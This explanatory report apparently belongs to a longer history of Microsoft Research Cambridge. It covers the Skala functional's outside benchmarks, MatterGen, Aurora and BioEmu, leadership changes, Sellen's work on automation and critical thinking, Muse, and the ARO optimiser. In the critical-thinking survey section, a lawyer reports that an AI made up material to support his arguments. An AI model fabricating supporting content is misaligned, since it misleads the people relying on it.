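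The table omits some strong competitors. Luise and colleagues mention a more computationally demanding type of hybrid, built partly from a neural network, that scores 2.47, although its developers trained it on some of the GMTKN55 problems. *Consistent GMTKN55 and molecular-crystal accuracy using minimally empirical DFT with XDM(Z) dispersion* (2026) calls Skala's performance "markedly impressive" but rates DM21, a learned functional that Google introduced in 2021, about equally. Unlike Skala, DM21 needs the computationally demanding hybrid ingredient.

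The second main test, W4-17, has 200 atomization energies. Skala's average error was 0.92 kcal/mol on the 183 molecules whose electronic structure resembles that of the training molecules, and 1.23 on all 200, which implies an average error of about 4.6 on the other 17. A single arrangement of electrons describes those 17 poorly, and Skala had no training data for them.

Skala has other gaps. It uses a separate, conventional correction for dispersion, the weak long-range attraction between molecules. Its training data include little on transition metals, which matter for catalysts. On its *Skala* page, Microsoft claims experimental-level accuracy only for the kind of chemistry in the training set, specifically atomization energies.

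### Outside tests of Skala in 2026

Microsoft Research announced in August 2026, in *Broadening access to Skala creates a faster path to predictive DFT*, that chemists could use Skala 1.1 in CP2K, a widely used simulation program. Work on support for Psi4, FHI-aims, ORCA and VASP was under way. Adding Skala takes some effort because many DFT programs process each grid point separately, while Skala needs information from several at once. *Molecular Implementation of the Machine-Learned Skala Exchange-Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC* (Pöschel, Pototschnig and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of 1.255 kcal/mol in CP2K on a small version of GMTKN55, compared with 1.243 for Microsoft's own implementation. The close match confirms that the CP2K version works, though some of the researchers were from Microsoft.

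The developers of CIDER, a competing learned functional, reported the least favourable result for Skala in *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces* (2026). They tested it on a newer collection of problems from *Gold-Standard Chemical Database 137 (GSCDB137)* (2025), which scores errors against a baseline of good hybrids, so lower is better. Skala 1.1 scored 1.45, an improvement on 1.62 for Skala 1.0, but ωB97M-V, which Skala had outperformed on GMTKN55, scored 0.99. Skala's errors were also more uneven than ωB97M-V's.

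CIDER's developers were promoting a rival to Skala, but Microsoft has released Skala, so others can check the scores. The new database includes transition metals and vibrational frequencies, which may explain part of the gap. Results on GMTKN55 alone are not enough to show that Skala is better than the best hybrids in general.

Researchers at CASUS, a German research centre that worked with Microsoft on the CP2K version, tested Skala on problems further from its training data, which included single atoms and molecules but no repeating crystals. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K* (Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues, 2026) reports an average error of only 1.16 kJ/mol (0.28 kcal/mol) for the energies that hold 13 forms of ice together. Skala was also about as good as common hybrids at predicting band gaps, which largely determine whether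 a material conducts electricity. But in a test on solids, it consistently placed the atoms too close together.

In *Beyond the Ground State*, Trushin and Kühne (2026) tested Skala on molecules in excited states, such as those that form when a molecule absorbs light. For 12 small molecules, with one standard treatment of electron spin, Skala's average error was 0.17 electronvolts for singlet states, in which two unpaired electrons have opposite spins. The best of three conventional functionals had an average error of 0.41. For triplet states, in which the spins are parallel, the corresponding errors were 0.06 and 0.26.

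Yet PBE0, a hybrid, predicted the gap between the two states more accurately, with an error of 0.09 against Skala's 0.18. PBE0 put both energies too low, so much of the error disappeared when Trushin and Kühne subtracted one from the other. PBE0 was also more accurate when the excitation moved charge from one part of a molecule to another.

Skala has therefore performed better outside its training data than the weakness in Bishop's argument might suggest. One likely reason is that the network supplies only a small part of the energy and ordinary DFT calculates the rest, whereas a full emulator works without that calculation.

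### MatterGen, Aurora and BioEmu

MatterGen proposes new materials with properties the user specifies, for uses such as solar cells or recycling carbon dioxide. The team presented it in Microsoft Research's *News & features* as a way to go beyond trial and error. A companion model, MatterSim, simulates how materials behave. MatterGen learned from DFT calculations, so the warning from Luise and colleagues about inherited errors applies to it. Researchers still have to make and measure a proposed material in a laboratory.

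Aurora is a large model of the atmosphere for weather forecasting, one of Bishop's original examples of a simulation that needs a lot of computing. Nature published the work in 2025. The team has also adapted Aurora to related problems such as tropical cyclones. Its main attraction is that one model can make several kinds of forecast.

BioEmu generates structures of proteins, which change shape as they work. It can produce thousands of structures an hour on a single graphics chip, according to Microsoft Research's review of 2025. The journal Science published a paper on it that year. For drug discovery, the model has to produce the right shapes in the right proportions as well as work quickly.

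### Amsterdam, Berlin and a new managing director

The team's sites have changed since 2022. Microsoft had earlier announced a lab in Amsterdam under the physicist Max Welling, and later opened one in Berlin under Frank Noé, previously a professor at the city's Freie Universität. In October 2023 Microsoft removed the information about the Amsterdam lab from Bishop's founding post and added a note that the details had changed.

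The Dutch group continued, however. Microsoft Research (2022) lists 11 people under the Netherlands on the team's page, last revised on 16 December 2025. They include Rianne van den Berg and Paola Gori-Giorgi, two of the three lead contacts for the Skala paper, but not Welling. The page gives the team's locations as the UK, the Netherlands and Germany and no longer mentions China.

Bishop's deputy was Bonnie Kruft, who had led data and AI for research and development at the drug company AstraZeneca. Like Bishop, she joined the team with a scientific background. According to Microsoft Research's *Bonnie Kruft*, she works in Cambridge and used DFT for her doctorate in quantum chemistry.

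Microsoft still called Bishop the director in October 2025, but the December version of the team's page lists only one leader, Kruft, as managing director. She seems to have taken over in the last months of 2025, apparently without a public announcement. By April 2026, Microsoft had changed Bishop's title from director to founder in his biography on its website. The biography also said he oversees a global portfolio of research on machine learning for the natural sciences. He may have kept a senior role alongside Kruft, or that sentence may be left over from his time as director.

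The change has no clear connection to the departure of Peter Lee, the former head of Microsoft Research who became president of Microsoft Science. In *Microsoft's departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team*, Herrera (2026) reported in October that Lee was leaving to advise the racing team on AI. Lee's job covered AI for the physical, biological and medical sciences, which overlaps with the AI for Science team's work, but Kruft had already led that team for most of a year by then.

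## The lab under Abigail Sellen and Aditya Nori, since 2022

Abigail Sellen, the lab's deputy director, succeeded Bishop. Her field is human-computer interaction, the study and design of how people use computers. The exact date of her appointment is unclear, but Bishop gave up the post in summer 2022, and Microsoft Research's *Transforming the world through deep research* named Sellen as director by May 2024.

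Sellen studied psychology and industrial engineering at Toronto and earned a doctorate in cognitive science in San Diego under Don Norman, one of the founders of human-computer interaction. According to Microsoft Research's *Abigail Sellen*, she spent seven years at Xerox's research lab in Cambridge and six at Hewlett-Packard's in Bristol before she joined Microsoft in 2004.

In the 2024 podcast *Ideas*, Huizinga and Sellen discussed those years in San Diego. At the time, engineers designed computers for other engineers, and a user could delete every file with one short command. Norman's group wanted to design computers for ordinary people, which was then a radical idea. Another group of psychologists, including Geoffrey Hinton, was modelling the mind with neural networks. Their work on back-propagation later led Bishop to leave fusion research.

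In May 2024 the lab had four research areas. Two were mainly about people, and covered making AI work fairly across the world and designing new ways to use it. The other two were hardware for AI and basic machine learning. In her statement on the page, Sellen put people "at the centre of what we do". Research about people was close to her own field, but the lab had been doing such research long before she ran it.

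### "Being Human"

In March 2007, Sellen and her colleague Richard Harper held a two-day meeting near Seville with Tom Rodden of Nottingham University and Yvonne Rogers of the Open University. They wanted to work out what human-computer interaction should study up to 2020. Harper told Microsoft's Rob Knies in an interview that many systems were by then fairly easy to use, so researchers could turn to how the systems affected people's lives (Knies, 2008, *Ensuring That Human Values Play a Central Role in Our Digital Future*).

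The report that followed, *Being Human* (Harper, Rodden and colleagues, 2008), warned that people who depended on computers could lose skills and self-reliance. Teachers already worried that calculators were weakening mental arithmetic, and the report asked which basic skills people might lose next. It also asked which tasks people should leave to "increasingly clever computers", and who would be responsible when those computers made mistakes.

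The report raised far more questions than it answered, and it tested none of them. But the lab returned to its subject once generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, reached ordinary offices. Andrew Herbert, then the director, had approved the meeting although his own field was distributed systems, so this research did not need a director who specialised in it.

### Lessons from aviation

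Sellen returned to the problem of dependence with Eric Horvitz, a colleague at Microsoft. In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Sellen and Horvitz (2023) drew on aviation, where researchers have studied automation for decades. They started from "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that automation deprives operators of practice but still requires them to take over when something goes wrong.

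People are also bad at monitoring machines. In one classic study, even highly motivated people could not watch for rare events for much more than half an hour. An operator who has not been following events may have to take over in an emergency. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines 747 relied on the autopilot during an engine failure, became disoriented and lost control, and the plane fell 30,000 feet.

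Airlines try to preserve pilots' skills by introducing faults into simulator training. They have also had to deal with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations or to do nothing until it raises an alarm.

Sellen and Horvitz concluded that people should stay involved in the work instead of just supervising it. In some cases the AI could check the person's work, as a spell checker does. AI systems should show how confident they are in an answer, and the person should have the final say. People could reasonably supervise less closely when the stakes are low and they understand the system well.

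Sellen and Horvitz accept that human control does not always give better results, since machines are more accurate at some diagnostic and predictive tasks. They therefore argue for human control partly because someone has to be accountable for the decision.

One of their own examples shows that a clear chain of command is not enough. In the 1977 Tenerife disaster, the deadliest accident in aviation history, junior crew were reluctant to challenge their captain. An AI co-pilot would need to follow instructions but also object when its user is making a mistake. The comparison with pilots is limited, because few office workers get anything like simulator training for software failures.

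### The survey on critical thinking

As director, Sellen oversaw work for AI, Cognition, and the Economy, a Microsoft research programme on how generative AI affects thinking, jobs and organisations. She wanted evidence on these questions instead of what she called hyperbole. The lab's best-known study of the subject came out in 2025.

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Hao-Ping Lee was at Carnegie Mellon University, and the other six researchers were at the Cambridge lab. The team recruited participants through Prolific, an online survey platform, and paid them £10 each. About 72% were under 35, and 97% used ChatGPT.

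Each participant described three real tasks, which gave 936 usable examples. For each task, they reported whether they had thought critically and why. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in doing the task themselves, in the AI's ability to do it and in their own ability to judge its output. They then compared how much effort six kinds of thinking took with and without AI.

Participants reported critical thinking in 555 examples, or 59%. To find out what went with it, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression:

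log(p / (1 − p)) = a + u − 0.69A + 0.26S + 0.31E + 0.52R + …

Here p is the probability that a person reports critical thinking. A, S and E are the person's ratings of their confidence in the AI, in themselves and in judging the output. R is the person's general tendency to reflect on their work, measured in standard deviations. The constant a is the same for everyone, and u allows for differences between participants.

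Each extra point of confidence in the AI roughly halves the odds of critical thinking. If the probability of critical thinking were 60%, one more point would lower it to 43%, whereas one more point of self-confidence would raise it to 66%. The evidence is strongest for confidence in the AI and the tendency to reflect. General trust in generative AI had no clear relationship with critical thinking once the statistical model included confidence in the AI for the particular task.

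Most participants also found thinking easier with AI. The table leaves out answers of "about the same".

| Kind of thinking | Less effort with AI | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 72% | 4% |
| Organising and summarising ideas | 79% | 5% |
| Applying knowledge to a problem | 69% | 5% |
| Breaking a problem down | 72% | 4% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 5% |
| Judging quality | 55% | 16% |

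Judging quality stands out because AI gives people more to check. Participants described spending less time finding information and writing, and more time verifying information and adapting what the AI wrote. A lawyer said the AI made up material to support whatever point he was arguing, so he had to check it by hand.

The stakes and the time available also affected how carefully people checked the output. A pharmacist double-checked a professional development document because an error could lead to suspension. A sales representative with a daily quota had little time to think about the output. Others wanted to check an answer but did not know the subject well enough.

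*Fortune* warned in its headline of judgement left "atrophied and unprepared" (Berger (2025), in *AI might already be warping our brains*). Lee and colleagues use those words in the study's introduction to summarise Bainbridge's argument from 1983. They did not find that anyone's abilities had declined, and could not have measured a decline because they surveyed each person only once.

The survey also relied on people's reports of their own thinking. Lee and colleagues noticed that some participants confused less effort in general with less effort spent on critical thinking. The survey began with examples of critical thinking, such as checking the tone of an email, which may have led people to count small checks they would otherwise have ignored. The sample was young, and participants spoke fluent English and already used AI regularly.

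People may trust AI most on tasks it does well, where checking less is sensible, so the link with confidence does not show that trusting AI makes people careless either. The survey did not assess the finished work, so it cannot separate the two explanations. Researchers could test them by giving people the same task with and without AI, planting errors in the AI's output and counting how many they catch. Lee and colleagues recommended task-based tests and studies that follow users over time.

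### Muse

The lab's machine learning researchers also started from what users wanted when they built Muse, a model that generates video game scenes. Katja Hofmann's game intelligence team made it with another Microsoft Research team and Ninja Theory, a Cambridge studio owned by Xbox. Kanervisto, Bignell and colleagues published the work in Nature in 2025 as *World and Human Action Models towards gameplay ideation*.

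They first interviewed 27 people who make games, in groups of three or four from the same studio. They concluded from these interviews that generated play should obey the game's rules (consistency), offer different possibilities (diversity) and keep the changes that a designer makes (persistency).

Muse was trained on about 500,000 sessions of Ninja Theory's *Bleeding Edge*, a combat game for two teams of four. The sessions total more than seven years of continuous play. The model converts each 300 × 180 image into 540 tokens, the units it processes and predicts, and each set of controller inputs into another 16.

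A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, then predicts the next token from the earlier ones. The largest version has 1.6 billion parameters and can process 5,560 tokens at a time, enough for one second of play (ten images and their controller inputs).

To test consistency, the team gave Muse one second of a real game and the player's controller inputs for the next ten seconds. They compared the video it generated with the real gameplay, using a standard measure of the difference between sets of videos. Larger models trained with more computing power generally did better, and the best examples stayed coherent for up to two minutes.

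Designers could also edit an image, for instance by adding a character, and Kanervisto and colleagues claimed that Muse kept some of these changes in the scenes that followed. The one-second limit probably makes this harder, because a character who has been out of view for more than a second no longer appears in the model's input.

The game makers had reservations about generative AI. A vice president at an independent studio said that AI could not take in a whole game and followed its rules inconsistently. Another studio's chief operating officer described design as thousands of small decisions, many of them unconscious, and said it was hard to know the right result before seeing it. A tool that accepts only written instructions is a poor fit for that way of working, so Muse lets designers edit images and controller inputs directly.

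These people were commenting on a set of imaginary AI features, not on Muse. The published analysis also concentrated on creative practice and barely covered whether developers feared for their jobs. A more basic objection to Muse is that it needed years of recorded play from a finished game. A studio inventing a new game has no such recordings at the stage when it most needs ideas.

Hofmann led the work on Muse, and the team included specialists in both machine learning and human-computer interaction. Muse appeared while Sellen was director, and the team used interviews to decide what a model should do, which is typical of her field, but this does not show that she set the project's direction.

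### Aditya Nori becomes director

Aditya Nori was director by January 2026, according to the Microsoft Research page *Aditya Nori*. It is unclear exactly when he took over from Sellen. A Microsoft Research page still named Sellen as director in July 2025, but it may have been out of date, since it described older research themes than the May 2024 page.

Nori had worked on programming languages and machine learning, led the lab's Machine Intelligence group, and run health research at Microsoft, including InnerEye. By June he was also a vice president.

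Sellen stayed at the lab as a vice president and distinguished scientist. One of her main subjects is now the provenance of digital content, meaning where an image or document came from and what has happened to it since. Her team studies how to present this information so that ordinary people can understand and act on it. Provenance can help someone decide whether to trust a photograph, but a photograph with a complete history can still have a misleading caption.

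### The ARO optimiser

Machine Intelligence, Nori's old group, does the lab's basic research on machine learning. In February 2026, researchers at the lab presented Adaptively Rotated Optimization, a faster way to train the large language models behind chatbots (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026, *ARO*).

An optimiser determines how to change a network's weights at each training step. Most weights are stored in matrices. For each matrix, the gradient G is another matrix that shows how the model's error would change with each weight. The simplest optimiser moves the weights a short distance against the gradient. AdamW, the usual choice for about a decade, also rescales every entry separately. Muon, a newer alternative, works on the matrix as a whole.

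Gong and colleagues show that Muon and several similar optimisers, once simplified, all take steps of this form:

change in weights = −η · R · f(RᵀG)

Here η is the step size, R is a rotation, Rᵀ reverses that rotation, and f is the rule that rescales the gradient. The optimiser rotates the gradient into new coordinates, rescales it there and rotates the result back.

A small example shows why the rotation matters. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (12, 5), and f keeps only the sign of each entry. Without a rotation, f gives (1, 1), which treats the weights alike although the first has more than twice the effect. Rotating the axes so that the first one points along the gradient changes the gradient's coordinates to (13, 0), and f gives (1, 0). Rotating back gives (0.92, 0.38), which has the same direction as the original gradient. A real matrix has many columns that share one rotation,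 so no choice of R will work this well for all of them.

The earlier optimisers choose R from the gradient alone. ARO also takes account of the rescaling rule:

Rₜ = QR(Gₜ · f(Rₜ₋₁ᵀGₜ)ᵀ)

ARO rescales the current gradient in the previous step's coordinates, then multiplies the gradient by the transpose of the result. It uses QR, a standard procedure, to extract a rotation from that product. Choosing the rotation that reduces the error fastest at each step made training unstable, and Gong and colleagues present ARO as a compromise between speed and stability.

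In their tests, AdamW needed 1.3 to 1.35 times as many steps as ARO to reach the same error, and Muon needed 1.1 to 1.15 times as many. ARO therefore needs as few as 74% of AdamW's steps, but each ARO step takes up to 3% longer, so the saving in time is slightly smaller. A developer who already uses Muon would save only about 9% to 13% of the steps.

These gains are well below the two- to threefold speedups that developers of other new optimisers have reported, but the comparison was stricter. Gong and colleagues tuned AdamW carefully, because earlier optimisers' advantages over it had often shrunk when other researchers tuned it well. ARO kept its lead in models with up to 8 billion parameters in use at a time, and in training runs with eight times the usual amount of data. In *ARO*, a talk by Ho, Gong and Ma, Gong expected the lead to continue in larger models. This still needs checking,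 because the biggest commercial models are much larger than those tested.

The reason ARO works is less certain. Some rotations of a language model's weights leave its output unchanged, and Gong and colleagues hypothesise that optimisers gain by moving between these equivalent sets of weights to find one from which the next step is better. In one of their tests, the choice of rotation affected efficiency more than the choice of f, which gives some support to their focus on rotation.

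ARO covers only one of the group's interests. In 2026 Microsoft advertised for a manager to lead and expand Machine Intelligence (Microsoft Research's *Principal Research Manager/Senior Principal Research Manager*). The advertisement lists memory, reasoning, AI agents, optimisation, human-AI collaboration and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) among the group's subjects, but names no alignment project. The new manager would help set the group's long-term direction, so its emphasis may change.

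### The lab's new mission

The lab also changed its stated mission in 2026. In March, the mission on its main web page was to "transform the world through deep research", the wording the lab had used under Sellen. By the end of August, it was to "invent the scientific foundations of the next generation of intelligence".

The March page had a focus area for technology that supports human agency, creativity and skill. The page with the new mission omits it but keeps the focus areas for hardware, machine learning and research engineering. It also no longer includes a line about the lab's close partnership with Microsoft's Nairobi lab.

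Hofmann and Siân Lindley, who had been a deputy director under Sellen, were listed among the leaders in March but are not on the newer page. Sellen is on the newer page but was not on the March list. The page gives no reasons for these changes, and they do not show that a project has ended or that someone has left. For example, Machine Intelligence's advertisement still included human-AI collaboration.

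By March 2026, Igor Tsyganskiy had succeeded Peter Lee as head of Microsoft Research. GeekWire reported that Tsyganskiy would remain Microsoft's chief information security officer, and that he wanted to continue basic research and put its results to practical use.

The Cambridge lab belongs to this research division and is separate from Microsoft AI, which Mustafa Suleyman leads. Microsoft AI has its own base in London, which Microsoft announced in 2024 as an addition to the Cambridge lab. Technology Record's *New Microsoft AI Hub to open in London* describes the base's work as improving language models and building the infrastructure and tools for them. The two overlap on language models, as ARO shows, but the Cambridge lab also designs data-centre hardware and studies how people use computers.
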